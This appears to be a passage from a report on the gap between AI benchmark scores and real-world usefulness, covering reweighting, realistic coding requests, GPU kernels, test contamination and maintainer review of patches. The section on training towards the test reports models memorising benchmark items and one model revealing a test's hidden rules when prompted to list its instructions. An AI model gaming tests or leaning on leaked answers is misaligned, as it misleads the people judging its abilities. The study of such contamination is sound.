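The formula assumes that the success rate within each type is the same in the test and in use. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) derives it for prediction models on the assumption that the relationship between inputs and answers stays the same. At the invented company, success rates change with both the set-up and the engineers' standard, so reweighting estimates only the tasks part and gives 52%, not 46.5%. The estimate of that part can also be wrong if the types are too coarse. If "vague" means one missing detail in the test and four in the company's inbox, the 40% is too high.

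Every type that occurs in use must also occur in the test. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) states this condition for training data. Suppose 20% of the company's requests come with a screenshot, and the test has none. The weight for that type would be 0.2 divided by zero. If the other 80% keep their proportions of clear and vague, they contribute 41.6 points, and the requests with screenshots add anywhere from 0 to 20, so you know only that V₁ lies between 41.6% and 61.6%. Leaving the screenshots out and rescaling the rest gives 52% again, but this assumes, without any check, that the model succeeds on 52% of requests with screenshots.

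A task type that is rare in the test causes a milder form of the same problem. If the company's benchmark had 500 tasks, only 50 would be vague, and after reweighting each would count 21 times as much as a clear one. The margin of error on the reweighted 52% would be about 10 points either way, compared with under 4 for the original 76%.

Several recent papers apply reweighting to language models:

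- *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes that benchmark publishers add scores weighted for a few standard kinds of deployment. It notes that GLUE and SuperGLUE, two older collections of language tests, mostly give every task equal weight, however often anybody needs it. Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on answers to their own prompts, comes closer to real use, but its mix is that of the site's visitors.
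- *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) develops estimates of such deployment-weighted scores. It assumes both that the test covers every kind of case found in use and that the model behaves the same way on each.
- *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) predicts a model's score on a new programming benchmark from its results on old ones. It rests on the premise that, for a fixed model and scoring rule, average performance depends only on the mix of prompts.

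That premise is reasonable for moving from one programming test to another, but much less so for moving from a test to office work, where the tools and the standard also change.

### Why the ranking can survive when the level doesn't

If one model is better than another on every type of task, it will be better under any mix. And if users reject a quarter of every model's passing outputs, all the scores fall but the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change when models have different strengths. Suppose a rival to the company's model succeeds on 70% of clear requests and 60% of vague ones. The rival scores 69% on the benchmark and the company's model scores 76%, but with the company's mix of requests the rival leads by 63% to 52%. The two models tie when two thirds of the requests are clear.

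*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) proves a more general result for tasks of varying difficulty. The closer a benchmark's mix of difficulties is to the intended mix, the smaller the maximum error in the measured difference between two models.

The classic experiment is the rebuilt ImageNet test, where scores fell but the order largely held. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues went back to Flickr, the source of the original photographs, chose pictures from a similar period and gave hired workers the original labelling instructions. AlexNet, a famous early model, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed in 64th place. The top model fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and slipped to third. A straight line describes the results well:

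new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

The models and scoring were unchanged, so the change of tasks accounts for the whole drop. Recht and colleagues split it further into chance, tuning and a real difference between the two sets of images. Chance can account for only about a percentage point, since the new set has 10,000 images. If researchers' years of tuning models on the old images had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, but they generally lost slightly less than older ones. The likely cause is therefore that the new images are slightly harder. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the old set.

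Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for such lines elsewhere, using more than 3,000 trained models. After they rescaled the axes, a line explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy between ImageNet and its rebuilt version, and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. A line did not fit the results for slides of breast tissue from a hospital not in the training data. Among models that were 95% accurate on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that mislabelled training data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that models with higher scores do worse on the new data.

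We have less reason to expect a common line for language models. Most of the classifiers in each of Miller's comparisons learned from the same training images, whereas language model developers choose their own data, so a test may resemble one model's training data more than another's. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) tested models on GSM1k, a rebuilt version of the GSM8K school problems. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did better on the original, while other families showed the pattern less strongly or not at all. When the gap differs between families, models can rank differently on the two tests.

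Small changes in a benchmark's wording mostly preserve the broad ranking of models. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) paraphrased the questions of six benchmarks and found lower scores but largely the same rankings. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) also found lower scores when it replaced words in three benchmarks, but reports that the ranking of its 23 models changed. Much of this disagreement may come from how close the models' scores were to each other. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran 15 models with three versions of its prompts. A typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 between versions, while the best and worst models were 0.242 apart. The top and bottom groups stayed separate, but models in the middle, where scores were close, often swapped places over differences too small to matter. A buyer can trust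 such a ranking to distinguish the top group from the bottom one, but not to show whether the model in seventh place is better than the one in ninth.

Average scores also carry over to new questions better than scores on single subjects. *YourBench* (2025) automatically generated new versions of seven subjects from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and gave them to eight models. Ranking the models by average score gave the same order on the old and new versions. But across the 56 combinations of model and subject, the correlation between old and new scores was only 0.38, so the averages are weak evidence for a law firm that cares about a single subject.

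Rankings become less dependable when the task changes. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that models ranked differently on GSM8K and on MathQA, another set of mathematics problems. The two rankings were much more alike once every model had been trained on the kind of problem in the test. This helps a developer who plans to train the model further, but not a buyer who will use it as sold. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared models' rankings on tests of common sense with their rankings on practical tasks. Models typically moved six or seven places, and few of the top three stayed in the top three. Some of the models were from 2022 and 2023 and had not been trained to follow instructions, so the rankings of current products may change less.

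A model's result on one changed test is also a weak guide to its result on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other datasets. OPT 30B, a model from 2022, scored 86.0% on one and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%. Even after the researchers removed the effect of how well each model did on its original dataset, scores on some pairs of tests rose and fell together for one model but moved in opposite directions for another, with no overall pattern. They studied only this task and models of up to 32 billion parameters.

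### Observation, action, transition and reward

For agents, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, propose a different split. They borrow it from robotics, where a robot that walks well in a simulator may fall over in a corridor. Engineers describe such a robot with a *Markov decision process*, in which it observes its surroundings, acts, sees the situation change and receives a reward. Liu and colleagues define the gap, much as here, as performance in simulation minus performance in the real environment, and trace it to those same elements:

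- **Observation:** the agent receives typos, other languages or a poor speech transcript. These mostly belong to the tasks part.
- **Action:** the real collection of tools includes duplicates and misleading names, which is a matter of set-up.
- **Transition:** other software times out or returns half an answer. This too is set-up.
- **Reward:** the test counts correct answers and ignores time and money, as a scoring rule may do.

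Their scheme is more detailed than the four-part split about how an agent interacts with other software, and it leads directly to stress tests, in which a tester can add typos or make a tool time out while the correct action stays the same. The scheme has no separate category for users who reply and make corrections. Their formula also applies the same measure in simulation and in reality, so it can't by itself account for a user whose standard is stricter than the test's. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't measure how much each element contributes.

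Its worked example is an observation gap. A user writes in Chinese, and the agent understands the request and picks the right tool, but fills in a value in Chinese where the software accepts only English. Liu and colleagues take these error rates from an earlier study of tool calls by Luo and colleagues:

| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |
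| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |

All five models make fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, so trouble with less common languages can't be the main explanation. The error occurs only when the request is in Chinese and the software accepts only English values, which makes it an interaction of the kind Biewen describes. Liu and colleagues assign it to observation, and it would count under tasks in the four-part split, but a company could remove it by changing the set-up so that the software accepts Chinese values.

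The models' ranking differs between languages, as do their scores. GPT-5 comes fourth in English and first in Chinese. An office that works in both languages can use the reweighting formula to choose between models. If its requests and tools resemble those in the study, Granite makes fewer errors than GPT-5 when more than about 56% of requests are in English.

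## Test tasks compared with the tasks people bring

Reweighting can correct for a test that has too few vague requests, but only if it has some. Benchmarks rarely include some kinds of work, because their builders need tasks that an outsider can do from the instructions alone, that have an agreed aim, and that are easy to mark. These requirements are reasonable, but each excludes part of what people do at work.

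### What the requirements leave out

Kwa and colleagues accept that METR's self-contained tasks need much less context than the average task in the middle of a larger project. By context they mean information that experienced employees use but that most outside experts lack and the task description leaves out. For example, someone who has maintained a software package for years remembers its earlier bugs and knows where to look and whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

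METR used five issues in its internal software to estimate roughly how much knowing the code speeds up work. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the issues as the people who maintained the code. On one issue the maintainer needed 5 minutes and the contractor 81, and both fixes were ready to add to the project. On another the times were 20 and 113 minutes, and the contractor's fix still needed changes. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, all models from 2024, did about as well on these issues as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. Five issues is a tiny sample, but the result fits METR's comparison of its tasks to the work of a new hire or a freelancer.

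A test task needs an agreed aim, so tests tend to leave out conflicts between aims. For example, people who use code for graphics processors care about both speed and memory, but most tests reward only speed. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) measured both. Of the correct programs written by GPT-5.5, the best model in the test, 28% had higher peak memory use than the code they were meant to replace. A company whose processors have little memory to spare might have to reject such a program even if it were faster.

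Inexpensive marking is usually done by a program, which restricts the form of the answer and leaves little room for judgement. The program also doesn't check conventions that nobody has written down. Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, had the maintainers of open-source projects write down their standards for its benchmark. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, each maintainer spent more than 40 hours per task, though Cognition has an interest in stressing the effort because it is promoting the benchmark. At 40 hours per task, a set of 500 tasks, the size of SWE-bench Verified, would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of one person's working time.

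Kwa and colleagues list other things METR's tasks mostly lack. The model doesn't have to coordinate or compete with anyone, it rarely has to ration a scarce resource, and its environment changes little unless the model changes it. A single mistake has serious consequences in only a few of the tasks, partly because paying people to do such tasks for the human comparison would cost more.

However, users select tasks too. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) cites the institute's own polling, in which people who use AI at work mostly use it for only part of a task. If an accountant gives a model only the tidy part of a job, the model's task resembles a benchmark task more than the whole job does. You therefore have to look at actual requests to find out how much test tasks differ from the tasks people bring. This is easiest in programming, where developers' sessions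 with AI agents leave a record.

### RealSWE: the same bugs, described as users describe them

In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) kept the programming tasks of two benchmarks and changed only how somebody asks for them. They took the first request from each session in SWE-chat, a public collection of more than 6,000 sessions between developers and coding agents, and kept the 718 that asked for programming work. They compared these requests with 1,229 problem descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, which is harder and uses larger projects.

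GPT-5.4 sorted the contents of each request into categories based on GitHub's standard issue forms. A bug report can contain the problem, the desired behaviour, steps to reproduce the bug, details of the computer environment, and additional information such as links and dates. A feature request can contain the feature, the motivation for it, and additional information.

Most real requests (88%) contained only the problem or feature, with or without additional information, compared with 7% of the benchmark descriptions. A user might write only that the program crashes on empty input, while a benchmark issue would also specify whether the program should return an empty list or show a warning. The difference in length was smaller. Real requests averaged 1,427 characters, compared with 1,672 for the tersest of the four coding benchmarks that Kim and colleagues measured.

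To turn a benchmark issue into a realistic request, they did the following:

1. GPT-5.4 divided the description into sentences and assigned each one to a category, without rewriting it.
2. GPT-5.4 rewrote the text in the casual style of SWE-chat, but left code, error messages and file paths alone.
3. The researchers removed categories until the mix matched real requests. About three quarters of the tasks kept only the problem or feature, and the others also kept the additional information.

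Only 403 descriptions contained every category, and 22 of those failed a quality check, leaving 381 tasks (192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests). The selected tasks were no easier than the excluded ones. Seven models attempted both versions three times, using the same simple agent software. The table shows the percentage of tasks they solved and the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Original | Realistic | Change | Bug fixes | Features |
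|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9 | 45.9 | −8.0 | −10.4 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1 | 43.5 | −6.6 | −9.2 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7 | 41.6 | −8.0 | −11.8 | −4.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1 | 44.0 | −5.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4 | 40.7 | −7.7 | −9.4 | −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1 | 36.7 | −5.4 | −10.2 | −0.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1 | 30.1 | −4.0 | −5.2 | −2.8 |

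Every model scored lower on the realistic requests, by 6.4 points on average, or about 14% of its original score. Six of the seven also cost slightly more to run, presumably because they searched the code for details the requests left out.

The best model and the bottom three kept their places. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth to second, overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Kim and colleagues report a statistically significant shift of 3.7 points between MiMo and Qwen, but the scores in their table imply a shift of only 1.5. The two models were a point apart before the change and half a point after it, so I would treat them as tied both times. Price is a better reason to choose between them, since MiMo cost 6.5 cents per realistic task and Qwen cost 16.1.

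Scores fell by an average of 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on features. To find out why, the researchers removed one kind of information at a time and tested four of the models. The casual style alone made no significant difference. For bugs, removing the additional information, the environment details and the steps to reproduce lowered scores by only 1.8 points altogether. Removing the desired behaviour then lowered them by another 8.0. A feature request already describes what the user wants the program to do, which probably explains why scores fell less on features. Leaving out the motivation for a feature lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, though the drop was clear for only one of the four models.

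When reporting a bug, it helps to say what should have happened. This is easy to do, but only about 5% of real requests include the desired behaviour or the motivation.

The 6.4 points may overstate what users lose. The hidden tests could still fail a model for handling empty input sensibly but differently from the original project, and there was no user to accept or correct its choice. The study also left out the strongest models, such as GPT-5.6 and Opus 5, which may be better at working out what a user wants. However, the study made only the requests more realistic. The code still came from the benchmarks' open-source projects, so the results don't show how well models would work on a company's own code.

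### Requirements that arrive later

In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used SWE-chat differently, to try to recover the whole task a developer had in mind, including what the developer said after the first message. Their software matched conversations with the resulting code changes, and a language model then wrote a complete task description from the full record.

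In 87.6% of the resulting tasks, at least one requirement depended on something the user said after the opening message. About 14% of the tasks extended over several sessions. For these, descriptions written from the first message alone fully covered 26% of the requirements, compared with 75% for descriptions written from the full record. For single-session tasks, the figures were 49% and 78%. Later sessions often changed the task as well as adding to it. Of the roles the researchers assigned to these sessions, 27.6% were modifying or replacing an earlier requirement. A test that gives the model one fixed description has no requirements that arrive or change partway through.

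In the benchmark that Lu and colleagues built from these records, the model also receives the finished description and works alone. The usual requirements for test tasks excluded much of the real work. The researchers began with 5,851 sessions and ended with 242 tasks. They removed small edits, documentation-only changes, work that needed outside passwords or special hardware, and tasks for which they couldn't produce a reliable description or test.

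The best combination of model and agent software solved 39.3% of the 242 tasks. Nobody has tested the same tasks in ordinary benchmark form, so the gap can't be calculated from this score. A second set of 56 tasks, from a company's internal code, allows a rougher comparison. GPT-5.6 Terra solved between 15.5% and 20.8% of them, depending on the agent software, against 25.2% to 26.4% of the public tasks. The company set is small and comes from a single codebase, so the difference could be due to chance or to harder tasks. Local coding conventions may explain part of it, since a language model checking code quality rejected 12.6% of the patches that had passed the company tests, compared with 2.1% for the public projects.

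### Code that is faster alone and slower in the full program

A task can change when you take it out of its surroundings, even if the instructions are complete. Graphics processors (GPUs) run small programs called kernels that each carry out an operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Language models can write kernels, and a popular test called KernelBench compares the speed of these kernels with that of PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks.

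*LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that rewrote one layer of an image-recognition model. The new layer was substantially faster than the old one on its own, but it made the full model slower.

The cause was the GPU's cache, which holds recently used data and is much faster than its main memory. In the isolated test, the layer had to load new random inputs from main memory, which the rewritten code did well. In the full model, the previous layer had just produced the inputs, so they were still in the cache. The original code could also get them quickly from there, so the rewritten code lost its advantage.

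The result can reverse, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the old layer takes 10 units of time to load its data and 5 to calculate, while the new one takes 4 and 7. Run alone, the new layer is faster, taking 11 units in total compared with 15. If the cache cuts loading to 1 unit for both, the old layer takes 6 units and the new one takes 8.

Zeng and colleagues found other faults that an isolated test can miss. A kernel may read slightly beyond the end of its data, which can go unnoticed in a small test but crash the full program. Or it may speed up the phase in which a language model reads the prompt but not the phase in which the model writes the answer one token at a time.

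Even a kernel that stays faster may hardly matter to the full program. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, measured how much of a program's running time such kernels could affect. Across seven workloads it ranged from 8.9% to 58.2%. The saving is then roughly

saving = f × w × (1 − 1/s)

where f is the share of running time the kernels could affect, w is the share of kernels the model manages to speed up, and s is the typical speed-up. For a system that recommends products, f was 58.2%, w was 41.7% and s was 1.552, which gives the 8.6% saving that Agarwal and colleagues project. On transformers, the type of network behind language models, 80% to 86% of the time goes on routines that experts have already tuned. They put the realistic improvement there at about 1%, although a leading model had sped up 22 of 56 isolated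 kernels, typically by 23.5%.

The comparison also has to be fair. PyTorch can use a faster number format called TF32. When *KernelBench-Verified* switched it on, none of seven recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, produced code that was faster than PyTorch on average.

Models can still write useful GPU code. Zeng and colleagues built a system that tries each candidate inside the full program before accepting it. It sped up all ten language models they tested it on, by between 1.24 and 32.79 times relative to PyTorch's default mode, but it only sometimes matched code that experts had tuned by hand.

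### Messier tasks: lower scores, similar progress

Kwa and colleagues tested whether messy conditions lower models' performance by rating METR's longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task was novel, whether resources were limited and whether the surroundings changed during the work. Among tasks that took people equally long, models did worse on the messier ones. A company that can't reproduce its working conditions in a test might hope to correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from the model's score.

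The researchers also read 63 failed attempts, 31 by an older GPT-4 model and 32 by o1. The agents struggled most where they got no clear feedback or had to look for information. GPT-4 repeated an action that didn't work in 12 of its failures, compared with 2 for o1. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, although the tasks it failed were harder than the ones GPT-4 failed.

Progress over time was similar on the messier and the tidier tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. If that pattern holds, mess delays a capability without stopping it:

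delay = doubling time × log₂(k)

where k is how many times shorter the horizon is on messy tasks. Suppose k is 4. With the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues estimated for 2019 to 2025, models would reach a given horizon on messy tasks 14 months later than on tidy ones.

This is encouraging for forecasters, but even the messier tasks came from METR's own set. A program scored all of them, and none involved working with other agents. Kwa and colleagues say they can't rule out much slower progress on the work an AI would have to do to replace a software engineer. The pace does seem to depend on the tasks. For models from 2024, the horizon doubled about every 143 days on METR's tasks and about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. Part of that difference may arise because SWE-bench's estimates of how long people take seem too short for the easiest tasks.

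### Training towards the test

Even a representative set of tasks can stop being representative once developers train on it, because the training raises scores on those tasks but not necessarily on similar ones. Reweighting the tasks can't correct for this.

The GSM1k study, which used rebuilt school problems, found signs of contamination in 2024, and more recent studies have looked for it in current models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes contamination, which it calls "benchleaking", from "benchmaxxing", where a developer trains on similar tasks, practises the answer format or guesses what the marker rewards, without using the test items.

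To look for leaked test questions, the researchers tested four base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't yet been trained as assistants. They gave each model some solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test with their official answers. A question counted as leaked only if everything except capitalization and spacing matched. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced a programming problem, including the original typo "examble".

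ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and 80.1% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% and 0.8%. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which took it from first of the four models to last. DeepSeek lost only 1.5 points and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base only 1.3.

The recalculation is deliberately harsh because it counts every leaked question as wrong, though a model might have solved many of them anyway. ERNIE's GSM8K score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only 19.9% of the questions could still count towards it. ERNIE therefore got about 86% of those right (17.2/19.9), compared with about 92% of the leaked ones. Either the leak added only a few points or ERNIE had also memorised questions that it didn't write out, and we can't tell which from these figures. In either case,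 most of its GSM8K score is no longer evidence of how well it solves new problems.

*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) hid parts of test questions and had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 fill them in. All three guessed the missing parts correctly much more often on established benchmarks than on newly generated problems. This suggests that some of the older questions were in their training data, though it doesn't show how much this raised their scores.

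Agents can also learn about hidden tests. Terminal-Bench tests agents that work through a computer's command line. One task is to write a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and its hidden test checks that each of the four voices stays within a certain range. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, the model gave all four ranges, although none of them appeared in the task. Ranges for choral voices are fairly standard, so the model could have guessed them. Stronger evidence is that, while solving tasks normally, K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on only 1. An automatic judge identified these cases, so some of the nine may be false alarms.

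Practice on similar tasks is harder to detect, because a search for copied text would not find it. One way to look for it is to change familiar tasks slightly. MaxxBench alters a requirement or the starting code in 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, and updates the tests to match. In the paper's own runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% and 68.0%. Both drops are consistent with overfitting to the original tasks, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder. Testing skilled people on both versions would help to separate the two explanations.

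Developers can also make a score unrepresentative by choosing which results to publish. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model, and chance moves each score by about two points (one standard deviation). The highest of the ten scores will on average be about three points above the versions' true level, even if nobody trained on the test. Choosing which benchmarks to publish has a similar effect. Epoch AI raises the related possibility that developers with limited resources concentrate on a few prominent areas, such as coding, and neglect many other economically important ones. A buyer in a neglected area would then be disappointed by a model with impressive scores.

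### Progress on tasks unlike the training

Epoch AI has evidence that training towards tests explains only part of models' improvement. Models have become better at its set of puzzles, similar to chess puzzles, from a game that it keeps secret, although it seems unlikely that any developer trained a model on that game. In MirrorCode, another Epoch AI test, models rebuild large software packages from scratch, and they do nearly as well in programming languages with little training material as in common ones.

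Results on altered tasks support the same conclusion. On MaxxBench, both models kept more than 80% of their original success rate, and in the study by Kim and colleagues the average model kept about 86%. These drops matter to a buyer, but they would be much larger if the models had only memorised solutions.

Epoch AI is less sure about tasks further from the training data, especially those whose results are hard to check. A program can mark the answers to both the puzzles and the software packages, so they provide little evidence about work that depends on judgement. They also don't test whether a model learns on the job. To test that, Epoch AI has models play a long, complicated board game repeatedly. The models play reasonably well the first time, but have so far shown little or no improvement with practice.

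## Automatic marking compared with acceptance by users

Coding benchmarks mostly mark a patch by running tests on it. The software's maintainers usually want more than passing tests, but they would sometimes accept a patch that fails a test, because tests can check for something that nobody asked for.

### What a passing test shows

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the benchmark runs two sets of tests on each patch. One set fails until the issue is fixed. The other already passed before the patch, and if it still passes afterwards, the patch hasn't broken anything those tests check.

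The tests check only how the code behaves on the inputs somebody chose. They don't check whether the code is readable, duplicates a function already in the project, or comes with documentation. They can also miss faulty behaviour. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 33 studies relevant to how researchers judge patches, points out that a test can run a changed line of code without checking what the line produces.

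A *false pass* is an output that users would reject even though it passes the automatic marking. A *false failure* is an output that users would accept even though it fails the marking.

An issue from Django, a tool for building websites, led to false passes. The patch has to send a database password to another program through a channel that accepts only text, but the hidden test uses only a password that is already text. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found 25 patches that passed this test but would fail if the password were stored as a number.

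OpenAI gives an example of the opposite error. One issue is a request for a diagram-drawing tool to read Python's type hints, but the hidden tests import a function called "get_annotation", which is not mentioned in the issue. A patch that does the same job with a differently named function fails at the import, before the tests check what it does.

The two errors pull the score in opposite directions:

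S − A = false passes − false failures

where A is the share of outputs that users would accept, and both errors are shares of all tasks. Suppose 60 of 100 patches pass. If 20 of those are false passes, and 5 of the 40 failing patches are false failures, users would accept 45. A benchmark with equal numbers of both errors would have an accurate overall score and still give many patches the wrong mark.

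### Maintainers review the patches

The most direct measurement of false passes comes from a March 2026 study in which METR asked whether a 60% score means that a model can fix 60% of real issues. METR recruited four active maintainers of projects used in SWE-bench Verified, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. Epoch AI had already generated the patches in runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

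The maintainers reviewed each patch in GitHub, much as they normally would, and either accepted it or requested changes. METR didn't tell them who or what had written the patches. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had told the models to write any.

In the main comparison, METR counted every patch that failed the benchmark's tests as one the maintainers would reject, which assumes that the tests never fail a valid patch. To check this, the maintainers also reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of those issues.

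Reviewers are inconsistent, so a rejection doesn't always mean that a patch is bad. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted in real life. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

adjusted rate = share accepted / 0.68

A model with 34% of its patches accepted has an adjusted acceptance rate of 50%. The benchmark scores needed no adjustment because the human patches had all passed the tests.

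On average, the benchmark score was 34.9 points above the raw acceptance rate and 24.2 points above the adjusted one. These differences imply that about 58% of the AI patches passed the tests and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

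The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison with human work, but a team with equally strict reviewers will still see something closer to the raw figure, because its reviewers will reject good patches too. The adjustment is also imprecise. The 68% rate comes from only 47 human patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR leaves out of its intervals. Across that range, the gap would vary from about 16 to about 30 points.

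METR also tried a more lenient standard, based on how far each patch had progressed towards being acceptable. Human patches averaged about 90%, and around 85% of them reached at least 80%. When METR counted any test-passing patch above 80% as a success, the models' scores still fell by roughly half, so the gap doesn't depend on reviewers requiring perfect patches.

The adjusted gap varied by project. It was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so that reviewer's strictness can't be distinguished from the project's.

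### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't solve the issue or contained bugs, so the tests had missed a real fault. Others solved the issue but broke something else. The mildest reason was poor code quality, such as long-winded code or code that ignored the project's conventions.

The reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also had more that passed the tests without properly solving the issue. Claude 4 Opus improved little on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's acceptance rate, although many patches that would previously have failed the tests now had only quality problems. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly in quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models, even though it passed about as many tests as Claude 4 Opus.

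The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, with a standard error of 5.5, so the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. When METR kept only the models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, acceptance rose faster than the score.

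METR also calculated time horizons under both standards. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the horizon was about 50 minutes by the tests and about 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. SWE-bench issues cover a narrow range of durations, so these values rely on extrapolation. METR trusts the finding that the tests give a much longer horizon but draws no conclusion about how fast either horizon is growing.

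The models had one attempt, but a human contributor would normally revise a patch after reading the maintainer's comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't produce acceptable patches, and it expects that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The reviewers also lacked the automated checks that projects usually run on a new patch, although METR told them that the patches had passed a test-based marker. No model in the study is newer than Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which is now about a year old, so the 24-point difference could be too high or too low for the models people use today.

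### An earlier study with harder tasks

METR's *Research Update* (2025) had found a starker contrast on 18 issues from its trial of whether AI speeds up experienced developers. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a large JavaScript library, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to resolve each issue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff then read one patch for each of 15 issues and judged that none was ready to merge into the project.

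Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests, so it is less striking that none was mergeable. Even if half of all passing patches were mergeable, there would be about a 6% chance that none would be mergeable in a sample of four. The faults are more informative. All four patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and two had other quality problems. One had a fault in its main function that the tests had missed.

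METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make one of the four patches mergeable, about a third of the time the original work took. These estimates are very rough, but they show why a rejected patch can still be useful. If a patch takes 26 minutes to fix and would take 78 to write from scratch, it saves time as long as reading and checking it takes less than about 50 minutes.

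The two studies are too different for the change from none to half to show progress. The human solutions averaged more than 500 changed lines in the first study and about 17 in the second. METR's reviewers in the first study also knew that an AI had written the patches, counted missing tests as a fault, and didn't grade the human patches by the same standard. Both projects have strict standards, and METR notes that the agent might do better where documentation and formatting matter less.

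### Accepted code can be bad too

Maintainers also accept patches that don't work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that coding agents had written to make software faster. Of 30 that maintainers had merged, nine either didn't significantly improve performance or made it worse. Nearly half of the 30 changed what the program did on inputs that their tests didn't cover.

Rejections are just as hard to interpret. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research on pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). In one analysis, only 35.7% of the rejected pull requests from AI agents reflected a clear failure by the agent. Another found that a common reason for not merging was that a different pull request had already dealt with the issue. A third found no record of human review for 61.4% of the agents' pull requests.

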